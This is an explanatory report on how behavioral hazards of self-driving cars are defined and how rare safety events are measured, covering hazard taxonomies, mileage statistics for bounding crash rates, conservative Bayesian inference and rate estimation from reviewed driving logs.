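# Measuring and Mitigating Behavioral Hazards in Self-Driving Cars When Safety-Relevant Events Are Rare

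## What behavioral hazards are

A behavioral hazard is a potential source of harm in how a self-driving car drives and interacts with other people on the road, such as passing a cyclist too closely or driving into a closed construction zone. The car can do either even when every sensor, computer and brake is working. The term excludes hazards from broken components and from failures in running a fleet, such as badly secured cargo.

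Driverless cars now carry the public in large numbers. Waymo had opened its robotaxi service in ten US cities by early 2026, and Baidu's Apollo Go operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in closed freeway work zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Such incidents are rare relative to the miles these fleets drive, and serious crashes are rarer still, so engineers and regulators have to judge a danger that seldom results in injury.

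### The driving system and its limits

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. The usual reference for the vocabulary is J3016, from the engineering society SAE International. Waymo (2020) quotes it at length when describing its safety methods. SAE's "dynamic driving task" includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

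Engineers commonly divide driving into four jobs. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to identify and locate what is on the road, such as a van, a pedestrian or a row of cones across a lane. Prediction software estimates where moving objects may go next. Planning software selects a path and a speed, and control software carries out the plan by commanding the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second. In some newer designs, one neural network does most of this, which makes it harder to tell which job caused a mistake.

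In SAE's levels of automation, a Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, can drive without a person ready to take over, but only within its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system's makers designed it to drive. It might include city streets in moderate rain and exclude dense fog. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), a Waymo team, point out that two cities within the same ODD can still differ a good deal in how much rain the cars encounter.

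A release is a particular version of the driving software, approved for a particular vehicle and set of conditions. Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria and also considers the cities and size of the planned deployment. Safety claims apply to a particular release because a new version may handle the same junction differently, and an unchanged version may carry more risk in a city where its makers have less experience.

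### Hazard, event, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, hazardous events and harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which the automotive standards define as physical injury or damage to someone's health. A hazardous event occurs when a hazard is present in a situation where it can hurt somebody. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a car whose lights go out in the dark on a winding country road. The same failure in a lit garage would not be a hazardous event, because it would endanger nobody.

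Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after known hazards have been treated, and some always remains. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that an automated driving system (ADS) carries risk even when it behaves exactly as specified, because it shares the road with other traffic. The industry therefore defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and society judges what is unreasonable.

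*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The hazard is potential injury to a pedestrian. The hazardous behavior is staying in the lane at a speed too high to stop in time. The triggering condition, the feature of the scene that exposes the weakness, is the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area.

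Nolte and colleagues call the collision itself the hazardous event. Waymo's safety researchers place the hazardous event earlier. In the causal chain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a hazardous event leads to harm only if nobody brings it under control, for instance by braking or swerving, so a near miss can also involve a hazardous event. The term safety-critical event covers both crashes and situations that would become crashes unless someone acted in time.

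Most such events between road users begin with a conflict, an encounter in which two of them will collide unless at least one changes course or speed. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019) quotes a similar definition that traffic researchers have long used. The 2023 Waymo paper uses a looser definition that also counts encounters in which road users come unsafely close. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected action starts the conflict, and the responder is the one who must react, regardless of who is legally at fault. If a van cuts sharply in front of a robotaxi, the van is the initiator and the robotaxi is the responder.

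Exposure has two meanings. In the risk ratings of ISO 26262, a standard discussed below, it is how often a given driving situation arises. In crash statistics, it is the amount of driving, usually in miles, over which analysts count events. This report uses the second meaning from here on. A fleet that drives more miles encounters any given situation more times, so a company can limit the total risk from a new release by capping the miles its fleet may drive.

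### Two definitions of the behavioral part

In 2020, Waymo described its technology in three layers: hardware, driving behavior and operations. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues used these layers to define three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards come from design choices in the platform, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioral hazards come from how the car drives, whether or not anyone intended it, such as getting too close to surrounding road users. In-service operational hazards are the remaining hazards of running a service, such as loose cargo or an intruder gaining access to the vehicle.

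Favarò and colleagues concede that the classes overlap, and they defend the division mainly as a way to organize work across many teams. A remedy from one class can also address a hazard in another. For example, a rule that slows the car wherever something blocks the view is a behavioral measure, but it may make up for a limit of the sensors.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, define behavioral safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle's unsafe responses to, and interaction with, its traffic environment. Reactive failures are those in which the car fails to avoid or reduce a danger it meets, for example by braking too late when another driver cuts in aggressively. Interactive failures are those in which the car gets itself into such situations, or its own maneuver triggers a second incident behind it. Either kind can happen in ordinary conditions,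 and the team cites research in which more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

Their definition assumes that the car is fully functional. An outside examiner can also use it by watching what the car does, without knowing how it works inside. The team built two tests on that basis, one with set scenarios and one with simulated traffic.

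The definitions differ most clearly in whether they cover a car that isn't working properly. Waymo's class includes driving in a degraded state, and Favarò and colleagues list the system's status, nominal or degraded, among the dimensions on which developers should judge behavior. The Michigan definition leaves out malfunctioning cars.

A second difference, Liu and colleagues object, is that Waymo's scheme belongs to the development process and examines the system one part at a time. This is only partly fair, because several of Waymo's behavioral measures, including predicted collision rates, apply to the driving of the whole car. Liu and colleagues' own approach also has a problem, because an examiner who can't see the system's internal workings can't confirm that the car is functioning properly. If the car hits a pedestrian dummy, the examiner can't easily tell whether it failed to detect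 the dummy or made a poor decision, so the tests may well catch failures that the definition excludes.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sort hazards by cause. ISO 26262, which deals with functional safety, covers hazards that arise when safety-related electrical and electronic systems malfunction, whether from random hardware failures or from systematic ones such as software faults, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). Its vocabulary includes malfunction in the definition of "hazard", though a note allows the general sense. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary, reproduces both wordings. Under the narrower definition, a car that drives into a work zone with no malfunction presents no hazard.

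ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, such as when it omits what the car should do at a closed ramp. It may also be in performance, when the system fails to meet a sound specification in some conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. The sensor is not broken, so replacing it with an identical one would not help.

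ISO acknowledges that such a gap could be called a systematic fault. A separate standard exists because ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, whereas SOTIF work examines whether the intended function is itself safe.

SOTIF and behavioral hazards overlap here. ISO 21448 addresses to some extent how a car reacts to and interacts with other road users, although Liu and colleagues maintain that neither standard does. Its example causes of hazardous behavior include unexpected behavior due to decision-making algorithms or to a mismatch with human expectations, and it has a section on the insufficiencies of planning algorithms. However, a SOTIF analysis starts with the vehicle's functions and is meant to find their weaknesses, whereas the Michigan team starts with traffic and examines how the vehicle affects it.

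Nolte and colleagues offer the most workable approach. They first analyze the hazardous behavior without assuming a cause, which could be an electronic failure, a weak sensor, a poorly performing AI component or a gap in the specification. They then look for the cause using whichever standard fits. A single event can therefore be labeled behavioral for what the car did and also be classified by its cause under a standard.

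### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four situations. The second column shows whether the driving falls in Waymo's behavioral class, and the last column lists the standard that applies to the most likely cause.

| Case | Waymo's behavioral class | Michigan definition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed sensor delays braking | Yes, with a fault as trigger | Outside | ISO 26262 |
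| A healthy car enters a closed lane | Yes | Inside, if the car had detected the closure | ISO 21448 |
| A needless hard stop leads to a rear-end crash | Yes, car as initiator | Inside, interactive | ISO 21448, unless a fault caused the stop |
| A car lingers in a blind spot and never crashes | Yes | Inside, interactive | ISO 21448, if the specification is silent on it |

The failed sensor is the hardest case to classify. Late braking is observable driving behavior, and Favarò and colleagues write that electronic malfunctions may trigger behavioral hazards. It is clearer to call the dead sensor a component malfunction and to keep "behavioral hazard" for how the car drives afterwards. A car that detects the loss, slows down and stops somewhere safe has only the malfunction, but one that continues at full speed with half its view missing also has a behavioral problem that replacing the sensor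 will not fix.

When a car drives into a closed lane, its behavior alone doesn't reveal the cause. CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs in the 2026 incidents. This could happen because perception software misses the signs, because planning software treats the closure as passable, or because the specification never described closures. Read strictly, the Michigan definition covers only the second cause and perhaps the third. Waymo's wording covers all three, which suits a first report from the road, when nobody yet knows the cause. The behavior is hazardous even if the work zone is empty.

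In the hard-stop case, the driver behind runs into the robotaxi, and police or insurers may well blame that driver. But the robotaxi is the initiator because its unexpected braking started the conflict. If a van had cut in first, the robotaxi would have been the responder to the van and might still have surprised the driver behind. An analyst who kept only crashes where the automated car was legally at fault could discard the hard-stop crash, and with it the evidence that the car brakes for no good reason.

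A robotaxi traveling in another driver's blind spot has harmed nobody, and it is not in a conflict on the narrower definition, because two cars can travel side by side indefinitely without touching. If the other driver moves over, that driver is labeled the initiator and the robotaxi the responder. These labels leave out the robotaxi's contribution, which was to stay where the driver could not see it. Liu and colleagues use this example for the interactive half of their definition. Favarò and colleagues can also accommodate it, since they treat avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions as separate capabilities.

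Such a habit can be dangerous and still look harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the car lingers in another car's blind spot once every ten miles, that the other driver moves over in one of every 10,000 of these cases, and that both drivers fail to prevent contact in one of every hundred of those. The car would then crash once every ten million miles on average. Over the same distance it would linger a million times, often enough for a tester to estimate the rate in an afternoon of driving.

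## Why millions of miles contain little evidence about serious crashes

A habit such as lingering in blind spots can be common even if it rarely leads to a crash. Other dangers are rare for different reasons, and the reason determines which tests can find them.

### Three kinds of rarity

A rare outcome is harm that seldom follows from a behavior, even a frequent one. A rare situation is one that a car seldom encounters, such as a closed freeway ramp. A rare error in an ordinary situation is a mistake the software almost never makes in situations the car encounters routinely, such as running one red light out of many millions.

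Rare situations and rare errors in common situations can produce the same number of dangerous events per mile but need different tests. Suppose a car meets a closed ramp once every million miles and drives into it one time in ten. It also meets a red light every mile and runs one in ten million. Each failure then happens once every ten million miles on average. An engineer who stages the closed ramp 50 times on a test track should see about five failures. Staging the red light 50 times would almost certainly produce none, and nothing about the scene would suggest testing it more.

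Liu and colleagues think testers pay too much attention to rare situations. Their evidence is the figure mentioned earlier, that more than 90 percent of crashes happen in ordinary circumstances. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which doesn't give that figure. It does report that about 5 percent of the crashes took place at work zones or earlier traffic incidents, and that 1.8 percent involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93 percent, which is probably where the claim comes from.

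The data don't fit the claim well. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved Level 2 driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible for driving. The other 1,099 involved cars with an ADS, but a person was sometimes driving. In 67 cases, such a car rear-ended a human-driven car, and the ADS was not driving in 72 percent of those cases. The 93 percent also includes crashes in rain, which made up 11 percent of the total.

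A crash in ordinary conditions also doesn't imply a software error. Human drivers ran into the back of ADS cars 252 times, nearly four times as often as the reverse. And since most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, most crashes would happen there even if unusual conditions were far more dangerous per mile. Disrupted roads may be a weak point, because they account for about 5 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes and only 1.3 percent of the human ones, but we can't calculate the risk from those shares without exposure figures. The study shows that testers who look only at unusual conditions will miss many crashes, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes came from rare software errors, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Liu and colleagues draw.

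### What zero events can show

Counting crashes over enough miles would in principle capture all three kinds of rarity, since it requires no theory of what goes wrong. The trouble is the number of miles. If events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events in n miles:

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

For zero events this reduces to e^(−λn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5 percent. At that rate λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without a certain kind of crash, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no more than one per million miles. This means that a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of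 the time if the true rate were above the bound, not that the fleet has a 95 percent probability of being safe.

In a June 2026 update, Waymo (2026) reported more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta with no crash causing serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had roughly 1.2. If the robotaxis were as dangerous as those drivers, they would still have had no such crash with probability e^(−1.2), or 30 percent. The rule of three gives an upper bound on their crash rate of two and a half times the human rate, so these miles alone can't rule out that the cars are worse than people at avoiding such crashes.

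Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND, started from the 32,719 people killed on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. It treated each mile as a trial that the car passes or fails, which for events this rare gives the same answer as the Poisson formula. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human average.

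If one death occurs along the way, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in all. The Poisson formula then has to include the probability of one event as well as zero, which raises the 3 to 4.74.

Estimating the rate takes many more miles than bounding it. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a count of x events has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

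Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into time by imagining a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's robotaxis now cover more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as many as that fleet would.

| What the miles would establish about deaths | Miles | 100 test cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human average, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
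| Rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human average | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Rate lower than the human average, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

The last row allows for the possibility that a fleet, by bad luck, crashes more often than its true rate. A fleet that really was 20 percent safer would need to drive 11.3 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that it was safer at all. For a fleet that was 5 percent safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

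Less serious events take far fewer miles to assess. Human drivers have 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one are enough to show that a self-driving car's crash rate is no higher than the human average. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles are enough. The RAND report's most quoted finding, that developers cannot drive their way to safety, therefore applies much more to deaths than to minor crashes.

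The safer a car is, the more miles it takes to measure its fatality rate precisely. If the rate were a tenth of the human average, estimating it within 20 percent would take 88 billion miles, or more than 400 years at the current pace. Showing that the car beats the average would take far fewer miles. Driving 275 million miles without a death would be enough, and the car would have a 74 percent chance of doing so. Regulators may therefore know that a fleet is safer than human drivers long before they can estimate how much safer it is.

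Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, questioned why the RAND calculation should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. He said that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years (quoted in Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers). Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A large fleet's record can show in retrospect that it was safe, but somebody has to approve the fleet before it has driven those miles. Strigini compared this with certifying an airliner. Most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates, but it is hard to tell beforehand whether a new type will be an exception.

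A large mileage total also includes few encounters with any one rare situation. Waymo's total through March 2026 was more than 220 million miles, so a situation that arises once per million miles would have come up about 220 times. The rule of three applies to encounters as well as miles, so if the software handled all 220 without failing, the upper bound on its chance of failure would still be 3/220, or 1.4 percent. Software that failed on average once in every hundred encounters would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting through all 220 without a failure.

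### From a clean record to the next release

Companies would like to argue that a clean record over n miles shows the next release to be safe. But the 3/n bound applies to future miles only if the event rate is constant, events are independent, the software is unchanged, and future driving resembles past driving.

The premise of a constant rate doesn't require every mile to be equally risky. A mile on a wet road at night is riskier than a mile on an empty street at noon, but if each type of driving produces events independently at its own steady rate, and the mix of driving stays the same, the total still follows a Poisson distribution with the average rate. The rate may not stay constant if the mix or the car changes. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that it might hold steady despite small changes, because a simple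 backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could keep the overall failure rate low while the machine-learning software around it evolves. They call this a first approximation, and it depends on the backup catching new mistakes as reliably as it caught the old ones.

Events aren't independent when one cause produces several of them. A single crash can kill three people, so even the deaths in the national count aren't all independent. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, and a citywide power cut that turns off the traffic lights could cause errors in many of them in one evening. If failures come in bursts of ten, a record with no failures puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of bursts, but the bound on the rate of individual failures is ten times as high. Analysts can correct for this by counting each burst as one event, but only if they know how large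 the bursts are, which they can't learn from a record with no failures.

A long failure-free record can even reduce confidence that a car is safe. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modeled software in which one failure changes the probability that the next run also fails. They considered a cautious assessor who thinks failures might cluster but probably don't. Failure-free miles at first raise this assessor's confidence that the car is as safe as an average human driver. After enough of them, confidence starts to fall, because a system that fails in long, widely separated bursts would also produce a very long run without failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none, since they are evidence against clustering.

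That result is a worst case, and it doesn't mean a company should hope for crashes. In practice, it is a reason not to give the ten-millionth clean mile as much weight as the first. A company can reduce the doubt by showing that its less serious failures, which are common enough to study, don't cluster.

The premise that the software stays unchanged is the hardest to defend for a working fleet. In the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate earlier experience. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, and calls for some road testing of each version. If a company released new software every four weeks and drove 4 million miles a week, no version would accumulate more than 16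 million miles. Under this strict requirement, the lowest death rate the company could claim would be 17 times the human average.

Discarding everything learned from earlier versions also seems wrong, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged and engineers usually have reasons to expect an improvement. Earlier miles also remain useful when driving conditions change, such as when a fleet moves to a new city with different traffic and weather. In both cases, it is best to give the old evidence partial weight, which requires a way to decide how much.

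### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what an assessor believes before seeing the driving record, and updates it with that record. Littlewood and Strigini applied this approach to very rare failures in 1993, using airliners as their example. They found that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence that the probability of an accident was below one in a billion per hour.

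When there are few or no crashes, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody can justify a belief about every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design target. The method then computes the least favorable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

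Zhao and colleagues applied it to Kalra and Paddock's first question. They assumed a design target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the human average. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as an average driver. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

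The least favorable prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at the design target and the remaining 10 percent just above the human rate. The odds in favor of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, a 2.1-fold increase. Each clean mile is slightly more likely with the safe car, so over n clean miles the odds grow by a factor of e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two rates, about 1.08 per 100 million miles. Since ln 2.1 is about 0.75, n is about 69 million. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they must grow by a factor of 171, which takes nearly seven times as many miles.

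Much of the saving therefore comes from confidence the assessor had before the cars drove a mile. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, the past performance of similar systems, or formal checks on a simple backup system. These sources may not justify 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the mathematics can't determine whether they do. Strigini acknowledges that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it."

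The conservative method can require far more miles than the classical one when deaths have occurred. In one example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues tried to show a fatality rate 20 percent below the human average. The classical method required about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one, still starting from 90 percent confidence, required 79 billion. With that many deaths, the least favorable prior places that 90 percent confidence on an almost impossibly low fatality rate, which the deaths nearly rule out.

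A second belief is that a new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million, or nearly five weeks of driving at 4 million miles a week. If the assessor is 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, or ten months.

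The new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor held a strong belief about the old version's own safety, but only a weaker belief about how the new one compares. More driving by the old version doesn't always help. If it drives an enormous distance without a death, the worst remaining explanation is that it was exceptionally safe and the new version isn't, so beyond a certain point the new version needs more miles of its own. Even if the assessor is 99 percent confident in an update, the required testing would take longer than a monthly release cycle.

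The same mathematics applies when the surroundings change instead of the software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and must now be assessed for summer. In the paper's invented example, difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, which supports 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand.

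After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence in that claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove doubt about whether the comparison between the seasons is right. The example is also a favorable case, because it uses evidence from winter to support a claim about summer. A company moving its cars from a dry city to a snowy one could hardly claim that the new conditions are no worse.

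All of this assumes that the logs capture the failures and record the right information about them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned maneuver or overrides it. The monitor can fail by overriding a safe plan or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log counts failures without recording their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

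Although the four premises are seldom all true, Strigini argues that mileage calculations are still useful because they show what a record could support under the best possible conditions. If a company's miles are too few to support a safety claim even assuming that nothing ever changes, they are certainly too few for a fleet with new software and new cities. The calculation is therefore more useful for exposing exaggerated safety claims than for establishing sound ones.

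### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe how safety-relevant events are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them, which hinders both testing and training. They distinguish this problem from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which also affects driving and makes data sparse everywhere because the number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of variables.

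Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps. For each example in a batch, the training program calculates how a change in the weights would affect performance, then averages the results. This average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. If only a few examples carry information about safety, random variation among the others can hide their effect on the average.

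In an invented case, a model has a single weight, and each training example is a short segment of driving. One segment in a million is critical and contributes +1, which means the weight should increase. Every ordinary segment contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability, so these contributions cancel out on average and the true gradient is one millionth. The table compares an estimate that uses every contribution with one that sets the ordinary contributions to zero.

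| | All contributions | Critical contributions only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per segment | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Typical error over a million segments | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Segments needed for an error of a tenth of the gradient | 100 trillion | 100 million |

With a million segments and all contributions included, the typical error is a thousand times the gradient, so the next step is almost as likely to make the car less safe as safer. Removing the ordinary contributions cuts the variance by a factor of a million, which is one divided by the share of critical segments. Liu and Feng prove that the reduction is at least this large whenever the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the segment is critical. The example meets that condition because every contribution has size 1.

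The condition is most plausible early in training, when the weights are still close to random. Later, a network that has mastered ordinary driving should receive only small corrections from ordinary segments, so the advantage of discarding them shrinks. The assumption that ordinary segments contribute nothing to safety on average is also an idealization, since a car that can't hold its lane will crash. But the central difficulty remains, because even the better estimate in the table requires 100 million segments to collect 100 critical ones. Kalra and Paddock's 96 deaths follow from the same square-root rule. Discarding ordinary data removes noise but doesn't supply more critical events, which have to come from searching, simulation or changes to the training.

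Someone also has to decide which segments are critical. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses, in which the car did something right. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since the seconds before the danger arose can look like any other driving. An engineer looking for closed ramps can search for cones and signs. But a rare error at an ordinary traffic light has no such clue in the scene, so the segment looks like millions of others until the car fails to stop.

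## How rare events are found and counted in driving logs

If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits nothing, its sensors record a few seconds of data that are stored among millions of segments of ordinary driving, and the event is missing from every statistic until a person or a program finds it. The formulas for bounding the rate of an event require a count of how often it happened. For serious crashes that count is nearly complete because people report them, but for most other events engineers have to estimate it from an incomplete search.

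### From a recording to a rate

The search begins with detectors, programs that scan the logs for signs of a particular event, such as hard braking or a path that crosses a row of cones. A detector's recall is the share of real events it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged segments that contain a real event. Loosening a detector usually raises recall and lowers precision.

*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, describes how the company's engineers tune event detectors for very high recall and accept many false alarms, which human reviewers then remove. The first tier of reviewers rejects obvious false alarms and passes everything else to more expert reviewers, and the last tier decides what counts as a real event. The result is a rate, usually in incidents per mile.

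Reviewing every flagged segment takes a lot of labor, and Waymo wants estimates before the reviewers have finished. At any moment, some segments have a final label, some have passed only the first tier, and others are still waiting. As long as each tier picks its segments at random, an analyst can estimate the total number of events from the reviews finished so far. Suppose detectors flag 2,000 segments. The first tier reviews 500 of them and sends 50 to the second tier, which reviews 25 and confirms 10 events. Since the second tier reviewed half of the segments it received, the analyst estimates 20 events among the 50. The first tier reviewed a quarter of the flagged segments, so the estimate for all 2,000 is 80 events.

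In symbols, suppose detectors flag e₀ segments over m miles, and each tier t reviews nₜ segments and passes on eₜ. With three tiers, the estimated rate is

rate = (e₃/m) × (e₀/n₁) × (e₁/n₂) × (e₂/n₃)

The Waymo researchers model the real events, and the false alarms that each tier would reject, as independent Poisson counts. Under that model, they prove that the formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed counts most probable. They also prove that the estimate is unbiased at every stage of the review, so its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. An analyst can divide the flagged segments into strata, for example by road type or detector score, review some strata more heavily than others, and add up the separate estimates.

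### Confidence intervals for a handful of events

An exact confidence interval is hard to derive because the counts also depend on many quantities other than the rate of interest. With five strata and three tiers, the model has 20 Poisson rates, most of them for false alarms, and 15 sampling rates. The rate of interest is the sum of five of the Poisson rates. Standard approximations work well when events are plentiful, but the kinds of event that matter most to Waymo typically number fewer than five or ten.

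The researchers compared three approximate intervals. One, the parametric bootstrap, uses the estimated rates to simulate the whole review process many times, then takes the range that covers most of the results. Another, the Wald interval, assumes a normal distribution around the estimate, which can put the lower limit below zero when there are few events.

The gamma interval has been proposed for this problem. It treats the estimate as a weighted sum of independent Poisson counts. If reviewers saw one segment in four, each event they confirmed has a weight of four. The interval's limits come from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and never goes below zero. The upper limit allows for one more event of the largest weight.

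Simulated reviews tested intervals meant to contain the true rate 90 percent of the time. With 11 real events expected and few segments reviewed, coverage fell as low as 60 percent for the bootstrap and Wald intervals, while the gamma interval reached 97 percent. With 58 events expected, coverage was 82 percent for the bootstrap interval and 98 percent for the gamma interval. Only the gamma interval was reliable in all 100,000 further scenarios.

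They therefore recommend the gamma interval for rare, safety-related events, even though it can be three times as wide as the bootstrap interval. This is sensible when the estimate will help decide whether to release software, because an interval that is too narrow can make a dangerous release look acceptable. When events are common and reviewers have seen a good share of them, the researchers consider the narrower Wald interval usable.

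### The events that no detector flags

*Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* assumes that the detectors flag every real event and that the final labels are all correct. The researchers acknowledge that recall is hard to measure because it requires finding a few missed events among an enormous number of uneventful segments. Their intervals leave out this uncertainty, which can be larger than all the uncertainty they include.

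Suppose detectors flag 2,000 segments. Reviewers fully label a random 500 of them and find 20 real events, which gives an estimate of 80 events among all the flagged segments, with a 95 percent gamma interval of 49 to 124. The reviewers also check a random 10,000 of the one million unflagged segments and find no events. By the rule of three, events could still make up as many as 3 in 10,000 of the unflagged segments, or about 300 in the million. If the flagged segments contain 80 events, the detectors' recall could be anywhere from 21 percent (80 of 380) to 100 percent.

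Reviewing the other 1,500 flagged segments would help little. If the total came to exactly 80, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 100, but there could still be up to 300 misses. To lower that bound to 44, the difference between 80 and 124, reviewers would have to check about 68,000 unflagged segments without finding an event. A single event among the first 10,000 would raise the best estimate of misses from zero to 100 and the upper bound from 300 to 474. The best estimate of misses would then exceed the estimate for the flagged segments.

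An analyst could extend Waymo's method to cover missed events by treating the unflagged segments as another stratum, where any event would have a weight of 100. The 95 percent interval for all events would then run from 49 to about 430.

Social media companies face the same problem when they measure how much forbidden content their filters miss. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that estimating recall requires searching the posts that remain visible, where perhaps one in 1,000 breaks the rules. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows why purely random samples become impractical for measuring recall when events are rare, and looks for sampling methods that need fewer labels. In driving logs, reviewers could concentrate on segments that scored just below the detector's threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.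 This works well only if the missed events have such scores, and a red-light violation that no detector was built to find could be anywhere in the logs.

Labels can also be wrong, and some are hard to assign. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that brakes, and then nothing happens. The safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so a reviewer has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the label depends on that simulation. Their calculations assume that the labels are credible.

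Later research on driving logs has done more to improve searches for rare events than to measure what they miss. Better searches still help with recall, because a method that works on a different principle may find events the first one overlooked.

### Mining logs for rare scenes

Scenario mining means searching driving logs for scenes that are useful for testing or training. Unlike counting events, it can miss some useful scenes as long as it finds enough of them.

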